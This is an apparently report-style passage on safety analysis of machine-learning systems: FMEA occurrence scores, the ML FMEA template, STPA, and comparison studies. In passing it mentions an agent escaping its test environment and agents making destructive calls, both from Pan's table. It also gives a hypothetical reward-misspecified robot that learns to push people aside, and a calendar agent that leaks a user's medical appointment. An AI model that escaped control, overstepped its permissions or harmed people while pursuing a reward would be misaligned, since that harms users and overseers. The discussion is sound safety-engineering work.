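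The other common denominator is all hours of driving, day and night. If the test cars drove for 100,000 hours to collect these encounters, the rate is 3×10⁻⁵ misses per hour. An analyst may need an hourly rate because the military's criticality formula uses one. But this rate depends on how often the test cars met pedestrians after dark, which was 0.06 times per hour. A delivery company that works only at night might have 1.2 such encounters per hour. With the same classifier, its rate would be 6×10⁻⁴ misses per hour, 20 times higher.

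| What the testers calculate | Result |
|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians per night encounter | 5×10⁻⁴ |
| Frames with an overlooked pedestrian, as a share of all frames | 0.10 |
| Missed pedestrians per frame | 5.6×10⁻⁶ |
| Missed pedestrians per hour, test cars | 3×10⁻⁵ |
| Missed pedestrians per hour, night deliveries | 6×10⁻⁴ |

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) makes a similar point about automated vehicles. Perception errors can cause collisions only in critical situations, and the frequency of both the errors and the situations depends on speed, road type, traffic density and time of day. The analyst therefore does better to record the miss rate per encounter and the encounters per hour separately, and to multiply them for each customer. Even the miss rate per encounter applies only if the customer's encounters resemble those in the test.

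### Frequent errors in images, rare errors in use

Many designs don't act on a single output of the model. The architecture in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), for instance, adds a processing step that prevents, detects or compensates for the model's errors. In such a design, the model's errors are easy to count, but the occurrence score should be based on the much rarer failures that get past this step.

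 Pai works through such a case, a system that warns the pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A forward-facing camera on the aircraft sends images to a neural network. The system considers 12 images at a time and confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network overlooks it in seven or more, and the safety target allows this with a probability of 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. If p is the probability of overlooking the sign in one image, and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign altogether is

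Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1 the result is about 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows. The network could thus overlook the sign in one image out of ten and still be good enough. An error rate that high is easy to measure. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to bring the measured rate within 0.012 of the true one, with at most one chance in 1,000 of being further off.

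But the 12 images show the same sign from slightly different distances, so they are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If the sign is dirty or badly lit, the network may miss it every time. In the extreme case, it detects each sign in all 12 images or in none. With the same p of 0.1, the system would then miss one sign in ten, 500 times as many as the target allows.

Pai replies that the formula only sets requirements, and that testers must check the finished system with realistic sequences of images. Pai also argues that the requirements are cautious, because random errors lie between perfect behavior and consistent failure. That argument fails for a fixed error rate per image, since errors that cluster on a few signs are far more dangerous than errors scattered at random. Testers still have to demonstrate the 2×10⁻⁴ miss rate directly, which at 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000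 independent encounters with a sign and no misses. This is the same kind of failure-free testing that ordinary software requires.

Railway researchers face the same difficulty. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) study driverless freight trains, which must not fail to report an obstacle more than 10⁻⁷ times per hour. They conclude that a single learned detector can't meet this limit, and that estimating such small error probabilities by plain sampling would take too many images.

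One proposal is to analyze the network mathematically and divide the images that it recognizes as obstacles into classes. Testers then draw random images of obstacles until every class has come up at least once. Images that fit no class reveal obstacles that the network can't recognize. Calculating how many images testers need to cover every class is known as the coupon collector's problem. With 100 equally common classes, they need about 519 images on average. But if one class accounts for only one image in 100,000, they need at least 100,000 on average, so rare obstacles still require a very large test.

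Gleirscher and colleagues also pair each learned detector with a conventional image-processing program and combine three such pairs. They calculate that this design can meet the target if the detectors fail independently, an assumption they would check with another statistical test.

### Wrong answers from language models

Published error rates for language models can also have unexpected denominators. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. Because of the name, readers could mistake it for the share of the model's answers that are false.

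This rate is useful to a buyer who wants a model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge. It doesn't show how often a user will get a wrong answer, because that also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly.

In an invented example, Model A answers 60 percent of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest. Model B answers 20 percent correctly and guesses on a quarter of the rest.

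| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 25% | 50% |

Model A looks worse on the first measure, equal on the second and better on the third. For an FMEA row such as "model gives a mechanic a wrong torque setting", a demand is a question from a mechanic, so the second is the right measure to use. The analyst would still have to take that measurement on mechanics' questions, since a general knowledge test has a different operational profile.

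### A table with no occurrence scores

Pan and colleagues keep the failure rates out of their AI-FMEA table, which has no severity, occurrence or detection scores. Its 12 rows range from drift in the input data to agents that escape from a test environment. For each failure mode, the table lists the level of the system where it arises, its typical causes, the signals that reveal it and the controls that limit it. For unsafe actions by an AI agent, for example, the causes include vague procedures and excessive permissions. One signal is an attempt to make a destructive call to another program, and one control is an independent gate that checks each action before it takes effect.

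Some of the rows would be hard to score in any case. Drift is a cause, but a user sees a wrong output, which might equally belong in the row for brittleness or overconfidence. To get a rate for each row, someone would have to investigate every failure and decide where to count it.

Pan and colleagues calculate rates separately, from records that include *exposure*, the amount of use during which the failures occurred. They demonstrate this with disengagements, events in which a test car leaves autonomous mode, on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019.

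| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the apparent fall in its rate, about 2 percent a month, from no change once they allowed for monthly counts that varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. They also caution that a disengagement is not a crash, and that the count leaves out dangerous driving in which nobody took over.

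Pan and colleagues found no comparable field record for AI agents. Public registries describe incidents, but not how many hours the agents ran or how many times they used a tool. The researchers therefore use the incident reports only to identify causes, not to calculate rates. To get a rate, a company would have to define the failure in advance and log each occurrence together with the exposure, the system's version and its permissions.

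Critics of occurrence scores are right about a good deal. A general table can list a failure mode such as "unsafe action", which can apply to thousands of systems, but it can't give a rate, because a rate applies to one version of one system in a particular use. Developers can count an agent's unsafe actions in test scenarios, but they chose those scenarios, and the count doesn't show how often such situations arise in real work.

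Pan and colleagues still use probability, measuring safety risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. A company with good records could fill in the occurrence column for its own system by entering the number of failures, the exposure and the version in each cell. For the pedestrian classifier, the entry would be three misses in 6,000 night encounters. Companies don't yet have the records to fill in the column for most of the 12 rows in the AI-FMEA.

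## The view that the table should score the development process

Few companies have the records to calculate failure rates for learned components, so some engineers propose a process FMEA of model development. The occurrence score then reflects how often a development step goes wrong. A row might list "labelers overlook pedestrians in dark images" instead of "classifier misses a pedestrian at night".

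The medical table by Mercolli and colleagues was also a process FMEA, but it followed a scan through a hospital that uses a finished model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) covers the model's development, from the first request for data to monitoring the model in use. Bodo Seifert works at TÜV Rheinland, and the other five authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), they described the idea behind their method as "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model".

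### Reasons to score the process

An engineer can often describe the mistake that would introduce a bug, even though nobody can describe the bug itself before it is discovered. For example, the developers of the system that treated snow as evidence of a bear could not have listed that error in advance, but they could have asked whether they had photographed bears in enough different places.

A development process also outlasts the models it produces, so a team's record of mistakes still applies after it retrains a model using the same procedures, much as a factory's defect records apply to next month's resistors.

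A process table can also help a team find the cause of a failure. A panelist at Torc's event pointed out that when a model makes errors on the road, the training data may be fine and the labels systematically wrong. Engineers often conclude that the model needs more data, which won't help in that case. A process table can have separate rows for insufficient data and wrong labels, which a table of model errors doesn't distinguish.

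### The eleven steps

Schmitt and colleagues divide development into eleven steps and describe 37 possible failures, each with at least one control. The table below gives a shortened description of one failure for each step.

| Step | A possible failure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Requests come so late that the data are out of date, for example from the wrong season | State the season, place and time of day in the request |
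| 2. Collect data | Data gathered by hand don't match the request | Automate collection and watch for anomalies |
| 3. Ingest data | An intruder gets at sensitive data | Encrypt transfers and log access |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data reach training | Check files automatically against the expected format |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardize data cleaning |
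| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Train and test on different subsets in turn |
| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs make the model less accurate | Remove them |
| 8. Analyze model | The team relies on a single measure of performance | Use several |
| 9. Deploy model | The team can't undo a bad update | Keep a way back to an earlier release |
| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data, so the model looks better than it is | Collect an independent test set |
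| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance drifts without anyone noticing | Monitor for changes in the data |

Some of the examples are specific to automated driving: cameras and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) whose clocks are out of sync, data packets lost in transmission, and dust on a lens. Most of the controls are standard practice in machine learning. Schmitt and colleagues say that developers usually apply these controls when a model performs badly, and that the table makes developers consider them beforehand.

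They publish the table as an open template with the steps, failure modes, causes and controls already filled in. The team adds the scores and can change any row. The authors expect different industries, companies and research teams to need different steps.

The template keeps most columns of an ordinary process FMEA, including severity, occurrence, detection, the RPN, the effect on the larger system, recommended actions and the person responsible. It also has a column for *guide words*, such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", which an analyst applies to a step to identify possible failures. The four columns with new content are the step, the failure mode, the cause and the current control.

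A pre-filled table saves work, but a team may accept the listed rows and stop looking for others. The authors recommend using it as a checklist to make sure no critical step is missing. They also said at the event that it is no "silver bullet" for finding dangers nobody has thought of. A company that builds on someone else's language model also can't score most of the early steps, because it neither collected the data nor trained the model.

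### One row, from mistake to control

The paper works through the row on missing values. The table below adds invented scores and an invented application, a model that warns a compressor's owner when the oil pump is about to fail.

| Column | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data | Paper |
| Guide word | Missing | Paper |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data processing | Paper |
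| Cause | Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases | Paper |
| Current control | Standardize data cleaning procedures | Paper |
| Effect on the larger system | No warning before the pump fails | Invented |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 8, 4, 7 | Invented |
| RPN | 224 | Invented |

Suppose the company has 10,000 sensor records, 1,000 of them from compressors with a failing pump. A failing pump vibrates and loosens the sensor's connection, so 60 percent of these records lack a value, compared with only 5 percent of the 9,000 healthy records. An engineer who deletes every incomplete record keeps 400 failing and 8,550 healthy ones. This biases the data by cutting the share of records from failing pumps from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent, so the model is trained on few examples of the violent vibration it most needs to recognize.

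The paper's control is to establish a standard procedure for such gaps and follow it. If engineers have been improvising, this helps by making their work more consistent. But if the standard procedure is to delete incomplete records, every model the company builds will have the same bias. A better control for this row would be to count the gaps separately for failing and healthy pumps before deciding how to handle them. If that lowered the detection rank from 7 to 2, the RPN would fall from 224 to 64.

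The controls in the next two rows seem to be swapped. For incorrect scaling of the data, the paper recommends automating *feature engineering*, the construction of useful inputs from raw data. For inadequate feature engineering, it recommends recording every change to the data. The paper's control for choosing the wrong algorithm is to tune the model's settings, but at the event two months later, the authors suggested more relevant controls, such as training two or three kinds of model and comparing them.

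The headings also leave some doubt about what the team should score. The failure-mode column is called "Potential Failure Mode of the ML Model of Interest", but "insufficient data processing" is a failure of the team's work, not of the model. One analyst might score how often engineers mishandle missing values, and another how often the finished model fails to give a warning.

### The 2026 revision

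Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) report in *The ML FMEA in Action* that users ran into ambiguities when they applied the traditional scales to model development. To address this, they provide severity, occurrence and detection criteria made for machine learning. Such criteria can make two teams' scores easier to compare. To convert an occurrence score into a failure rate for the model, a team would also need data that connect the two.

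The revision adds two steps, illustrated with applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. In "Step Zero", the team defines the problem and analyzes the hazards of the whole system. In 2025 the authors had treated hazard analysis as separate work that a team had to do anyway. One panelist, speaking as a safety assessor, said that a process FMEA without a hazard analysis would be "problematic".

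The new "Step 5" is the construction of *ground truth* (the answers that developers treat as correct in training) or *reward signals* (the scores that a model receives when it learns by trial and error). This fills a gap, because none of the original eleven steps covered labeling, even though the panelist's example of a hidden cause was bad labels.

A reward can be flawed even when the data contain no errors. Suppose developers reward a humanoid robot for crossing a room quickly and forget to penalize collisions. The robot may learn to push people aside, as its training encouraged it to do. An analyst would miss this mistake by checking only data quality, but might find it by asking what the reward left out.

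### What the standards ask for

Unlike the 1980 military standard, SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* applies to "any product, process, or software". It doesn't settle how to analyze a learned component, however, and Schmitt and colleagues present their method as a way to meet three more specific documents:

- ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with vehicle functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor can't see far enough. An annex describes the need to analyze how developers train machine learning algorithms before release.
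- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers AI in safety functions in any industry. According to Schmitt and colleagues, it lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods but gives little guidance on how to do one.
- ISO's *Road vehicles*, known as ISO/PAS 8800 and published in 2024, covers AI in vehicles. Schmitt and colleagues write that it calls for analyses to ensure that developers apply rigor and best practice throughout the pipeline.

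The documents thus support analyzing the process, although none prescribes this table. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the model's behavior, with sections on limiting how often an AI system gives inadequate outputs and on choosing metrics and thresholds. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the document to an object detector and includes verification of the finished component. A process table alone would not cover that work.

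Jama Software (2025), a vendor of requirements management tools, expects the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series to replace TR 5469. TR 5469 only offers guidance, but according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 of the new series contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it in April 2026. If the final text requires a process analysis for learned components, companies will have a stronger reason to use a table like this one.

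### What the occurrence score measures

A factory solders thousands of joints, so it can count the cold ones and base an occurrence rank on that count. Some steps in building a model are also repeated often enough to count errors. A company can recheck 2,000 labels and count the wrong ones, or count the data packets that never arrived. But a team may choose an algorithm only once per project, and any occurrence rank for choosing the wrong one is then a matter of judgment.

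Cleaning a data set falls in between. Suppose the compressor company reviews its last 40 data sets and finds that engineers mishandled missing values in two. The rate is 5 percent, although with so few data sets the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 17 percent. Because data cleaning is a repeatable human activity, this error rate is a real frequency and a reasonable basis for an occurrence rank, but it is a rate per data set rather than per failing pump.

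To get from one to the other, the company needs to know how much the mistake matters. Suppose a model built from properly cleaned data misses 2 percent of failing pumps, and one built from badly cleaned data misses 12 percent. The average over many future models would be

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%

The company's customers all have the same model, either the good one or the bad one, and neither has a miss rate of 2.5 percent. If the mistake raised the miss rate only to 2.1 percent, the average would be 2.005 percent, and the occurrence rank would be the same as before.

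Shorthill and colleagues faced the same gap with ordinary software, and had to multiply the probability of a fault by the probability that faulty software fails on a demand. The ML FMEA's occurrence score corresponds to the first probability, and the 2025 template has no column for the second. At Torc's event, the authors said that severity scores come down from the analysis of the whole system and occurrence scores "cascade up" into it. An occurrence score for a cleaning mistake can't become a failure rate at the level above without the second probability.

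One author suggested working in the other direction, starting from a limit of, say, ten failures per billion hours for the system and deriving how reliably a set of 1,000 images must be correct. This has the same difficulty, since somebody would have to know how many dangerous failures a wrong image causes. The same author added that a team has to get the required level of rigor from the hazard analysis, not from the FMEA.

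Developers could measure the missing number for some rows by making the mistake on purpose. The compressor company could train one set of models on properly cleaned data and another on data with the incomplete records deleted, using several random seeds for each, and compare how many failing pumps they miss. This would be expensive for a large model, but it would show which mistakes deserve attention. The test set would also have to include incomplete records.

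Even with a perfect development process, a classifier will misread some pictures of a steamed-up oil gauge. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, instead bases the occurrence score on the model's error rate, so 94 percent accuracy counts as roughly 6 percent failure. That figure has the problems of any test result, but it includes errors that no one on the team could have prevented.

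### A part of the safety case

Schmitt and colleagues reply that they meant the table to be only one part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. At the event, they explained that to support a claim about a learned component, a team has to test the component in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and also show that it built the component properly. The process table is part of the evidence that the team built it properly.

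Scoring the development process is a fair answer to the complaint that the table contains no failure rate for the model, but it leaves open how much the process evidence adds. In aviation it can add a great deal, but Rushby and colleagues' argument for this depends on a good chance that the program has no dangerous faults. Developers who release a classifier with known errors can't make that claim, though they may be able to make it about a simple conventional program that checks the classifier's output.

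Process evidence is more useful for showing that a test result is trustworthy. If some of the test images are near-copies of training images, the measured error rate will be too low, and repeating the test won't reveal the problem. The row in step 10 about test data derived from the training data addresses this. A team that can show where its test images came from, who labeled them and how it kept them apart from the training data gives more reason to trust its error rate than a team that reports only the number.

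### Whether it makes models safer

The 2025 paper gave no results from a real project and listed a proof of concept as future work. In June of that year, its authors said that Torc had been trying the method on one of its models for several months. They also invited other organizations to join a group that would compare experiences and publish findings. The 2026 abstract calls the method "proven" and "practice-driven", but the four contributions it lists are the new steps with their applications, the scoring criteria, the mapping to standards and the perspectives from other industries. None of these compares failure rates between models built with and without the table, and no such study seems to exist.

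Such a study wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give several teams the same data set, with known errors in the labels and gaps like those in the pump records, and let half the teams use the table. They could then count the errors each team found and test all the finished models on the same independent data. The study would also show whether the table helps experienced developers or only reminds them of what they already do.

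FMEA's long record in other industries doesn't settle the matter. Perreault and Gallegos (2026), in *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, describe FMEA as one of the most widely used tools for assessing design risk, but their case studies at a medical device maker show familiar weaknesses in how engineers apply it. A completed table is therefore weak evidence that filling it in improved the product.

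The people who report on the ML FMEA also have a stake in it. Torc has to persuade assessors that the learned components in its trucks are safe, which will be easier if they accept the method. Seifert, the only co-author of the 2025 paper from outside the company, had worked there until about a year before the event. At least two of the 2026 paper's co-authors, Paul Schmitt and Krzysztof Pennar, were at Torc when the first paper appeared. The template is free, so anyone can try it, but so far the claim that it works comes mainly from the people who developed it.

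## The view that hazards must be analysed at the level of the system

An analyst starts each row of an FMEA table with a failure, whether the table covers parts or process steps. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues that many accidents happen even though every part of the system does what its designers specified. The table omits these accidents, however carefully the analyst scores its rows.

### Accidents without a failed part

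*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident that happened even though no part of the spacecraft had broken. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down as soon as it landed. Very sensitive sensors on the legs signaled the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software should not have been running yet, but the engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the ground.

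Another example involves thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the runway but are dangerous in the air. Software kept pilots from using them until the wheels were carrying weight and spinning. On a very wet runway the wheels slid over the water, so the pilots couldn't use the reversers and the plane ran off the end. A less serious case stopped the car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they did on a ferry.

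Leveson blames the traditional method of analysis, in which engineers divide a system into parts, study each part alone and combine the results. This works for an object's weight, which is the sum of its parts' weights. It works for safety only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and don't affect one another through feedback loops. Leveson thinks these assumptions were accurate enough for older electromechanical systems but not for systems full of software.

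Leveson agrees that nobody can calculate a probability for software failures, and says the same of human error, but the main argument doesn't depend on this. Even if engineers had known the exact failure rate of every part of the lander, they could not have used those rates to calculate the chance of this accident.

The argument is harder to apply to a learned component. Investigators could compare the lander's software with its written requirements, but a learned component often lacks complete written requirements. An analyst could count every harmful output as a failure of the model, which would leave fewer accidents in which no part failed.

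### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's alternative is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), in which the analyst treats safety as a control problem. In an invented example, a camera is pointed at a compressor's oil gauge, and an image classifier labels the oil level "normal" or "low". A program stops the motor when the label is "low", and an operator can restart the motor or override the program. Steam sometimes covers the gauge. The developers specified that the classifier should repeat its last clear reading when this happens, to avoid needless stops.

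1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses that people want to avoid, such as a ruined compressor. They then list the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard here is "the motor runs without enough oil pressure". Reversing it gives a safety constraint: the motor must not run without enough oil pressure. A hazard may not refer to a single part, so "camera failure" doesn't qualify.
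2. **Model the control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The operator controls the program, the program controls the motor, and the classifier's readings are the feedback. The diagram can also include managers and regulators.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to end it too soon or continue it too long.
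4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might act unsafely, for example because its information is out of date, and why a safe command might have no effect.

Newcomers can get stuck on the last step, so Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. The procedure should also help reviewers find gaps.

The table below pairs one unsafe control action of each kind for the compressor with the closest matching row in an FMEA of its parts.

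| Unsafe control action | How it could happen with every part working as specified | Closest FMEA row |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted: the program doesn't stop the motor when oil pressure is low | Steam hides the gauge, and the classifier repeats its last clear reading, "normal" | Classifier reports "normal" for a gauge at zero |
| Given when dangerous: the operator restarts the motor while oil pressure is low | The display shows that the motor has stopped, but not why | None |
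| Too late: the program stops the motor after the damage | The program waits for three "low" readings, and the camera takes one picture a minute | Stop command arrives too late |
| Continued too long: the operator leaves the override on after start-up | Nothing on the panel shows that the override is on | None |

The FMEA has no rows for the operator, who isn't a part of the machine. It does have a row for the wrong reading, but the analyst would probably enter a dirty lens or poor training data as the cause. Testers might then find that the classifier reads clear pictures almost perfectly, and the compressor could still run dry. The STPA scenario suggests a different remedy, which is to send the program the age of each reading.

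### STPA for language model agents

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method to a calendar agent, a language model with three tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. In their example, a user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the medical appointment. Each tool works correctly, so an FMEA of the tools would have no row for the leak, although an FMEA of the language model could have one for "puts private information in an email".

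Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy and the other people at the meeting value prompt news, so a leak and a delay are both losses. From these losses they derive two requirements: emails must not contain private information unless the user allows it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone about a change.

They then turn the requirements into rules that a separate program can enforce. One rule blocks private data from reaching the email tool, and another requires an email to each participant after every change. The program would check each tool call before it takes effect, so safety would not depend on the model following instructions.

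Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, using software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule the meeting and notify people. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for which data are private.

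Other researchers have applied STPA to larger systems of people and models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a safety analysis tool that itself uses a language model, and treats the on-call engineer and the check before a report goes out as controllers alongside the model. The hazards it lists include an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved errors. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) analyses a scenario for which others had sketched a safety case, and identifies several factors the sketch would need to address to give more assurance.

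### From the hazard down to the model

A team responsible only for the model can also start from the system's hazards. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai classify the ways machine learning inside a component can contribute to a hazardous state of the system. They call these *hazard contribution modes*. The scheme covers supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and they intend it for any type of system, whether or not it controls physical equipment. They also describe how developers can argue that they have dealt with each mode.

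A hazard contribution mode, unlike a failure mode, connects the component to a particular danger. If the gauge classifier reports "low" when the pressure is normal, most owners lose a few minutes of work. If the compressor supplies air to a worker's breathing mask, the same error could kill someone. The classifier's error rate is the same in both cases, but only the owner supplying breathing air has a hazard that false "low" readings contribute to. Pai's later fault tree for an aircraft's sign detector also starts from the danger, but adds probabilities.

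### What happened when researchers tried both methods

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA has found everything that FMEA and other traditional methods found, plus many more scenarios, at much lower cost. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) got a different result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, and they point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA.

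One study compared STPA and FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analyzed the system with STPA. Another did an FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results. The two analyses took about the same time.

| | STPA | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 22 | 21 |
| Also found with the other method | 11 | 13 |
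| Found with this method only | 11 | 8 |

The paper's text gives 9 hazards found by STPA alone, but its detailed list has 11. The 9 seems to come from subtracting 13 from 22. That figure is too low because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA rows, which is also why the two "also found" figures differ.

The FMEA found eight hazards that the STPA did not, which contradicts the claim that STPA uncovers everything. One was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had a risk priority number of 80, the highest in the table. Another was an attacker posing as a measuring device. The hazards found only by the STPA included unnecessary automatic braking.

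The types of hazard found partly support Leveson's view. Two of the 11 hazards found only by the STPA involved interactions between components, compared with none of the eight found only by the FMEA. The STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as late or missing messages. But five of the eight FMEA-only hazards involved software errors, which some advocates of STPA say traditional methods can't identify. Neither analysis found a hazard from human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do with this system.

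Each method had only one analyst, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Two analysts using the same method might also have produced lists that only partly overlap. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods "complemented each other well", and the numbers support that conclusion for this pair of analyses.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on a learned system, a product that generates images from text. They interviewed eight experts who develop or evaluate such models, held workshops with 15 artists, and analyzed three stages of the product's life.

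| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with text and image filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |

Both columns total 47, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally thorough. The researchers call the analyses illustrative, and the lead author did all six, spending 10 to 12 hours on each. A finding from one analysis could easily have suggested an entry in another.

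Using both FMEA and STPA, the researchers noticed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalized groups. The FMEA of data preparation had a set of rows for each filtering step. One failure listed was "sensitive data is inadequately filtered", with a wrong threshold as the cause. The STPA diagram also included the teams, which led the researchers to note that the responsible AI team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. At the next stage, they noticed that the product team never saw the results of the output filter, so it might set the wrong limits for the model.

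They recommend starting STPA before FMEA because the interactions between parts of a system are often harder to change than a single part. Neither method helped them look inside the image model, which they found difficult to divide into components or draw as a control structure.

Practitioners had raised the same difficulty in an earlier study. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tire as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and followed this with ten minutes of discussion, so the answers are first impressions.

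The participants liked the structure that both methods offered. Some thought FMEA paid too little attention to how people interact with a model, and many liked that STPA begins with people and their values. But they expected STPA to be harder to introduce because many already knew something like FMEA, and they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked. They also questioned how either method could apply to a language model with no defined use. One research scientist objected to estimating likelihoods at all, saying of some future risks, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

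Companies may not be using either method much. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that practitioners seldom try to anticipate the hazards of machine learning products. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. They found that the steps can be applied to all three, but need adapting where a model is opaque, acts on its own or has complex outputs. They did not run an FMEA on the same systems, so their study doesn't show which hazards an FMEA would have missed.

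### The case for keeping FMEA

Defenders of FMEA can reply that Leveson's criticism applies mainly to tables of physical parts. A functional FMEA can have a row for "protect the compressor from low oil pressure", a function that involves the camera, the classifier, the program and the motor. Pan and colleagues' table for AI systems also has rows for failures above the level of the model. The checklist in the 1980 military standard, which includes operating too early and failing to stop, closely resembles STPA's list of unsafe control actions.

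An FMEA could also have caught the lander's problem. An analyst could have written "leg sensor signals a landing too early" and traced the effect to the engines by asking what the software would do with a false signal. The analyst would not have needed to know about the unfolding legs.

Leveson's best answer is that an FMEA doesn't make the analyst look beyond the listed parts. The table could include a row for the display that doesn't explain why the motor stopped, but only if someone thought of that problem first. An STPA diagram includes the operator from the start, and the analyst has to go through every command. A careful team could get the same benefit by drawing such a diagram before filling in a functional FMEA.

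STPA is weaker when a team can't fix everything, because it has no step for estimating probability. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses and tracing each result back to them, but this only sorts results by severity. In Sulaman and colleagues' STPA, 15 of the 22 hazards were "catastrophic", and the method provided no basis for dealing with one of these before another. Some users apparently want scores as well. Berger's *STPA Guide*, a handbook from the Finnish research center VTT, describes optional extensions to the method and lists the risk priority number among its keywords.

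An FMEA ranking can also mislead. The attacker posing as a measuring device had the highest severity rank, 5, but an occurrence rank of 1 and a detection rank of 3 reduced its risk priority number to 15 out of a possible 125. Sulaman and colleagues give this row as an example of a misleading score.

The US nuclear regulator doubts that anyone can tell when a list of software failure modes is complete, and the same doubt applies to STPA. An analyst can check every command in the diagram, but can't be sure that the diagram includes every source of commands or that the scenarios cover every cause.

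### A miss rate for radiologists and AI together

STPA provides no probabilities, but researchers can sometimes measure how often a whole system fails. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues did this in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). For a randomly chosen half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists (*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, The ASCO Post).

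The table gives the main results. The detection figures are in a summary by Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The rates of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
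| Cancers missed | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

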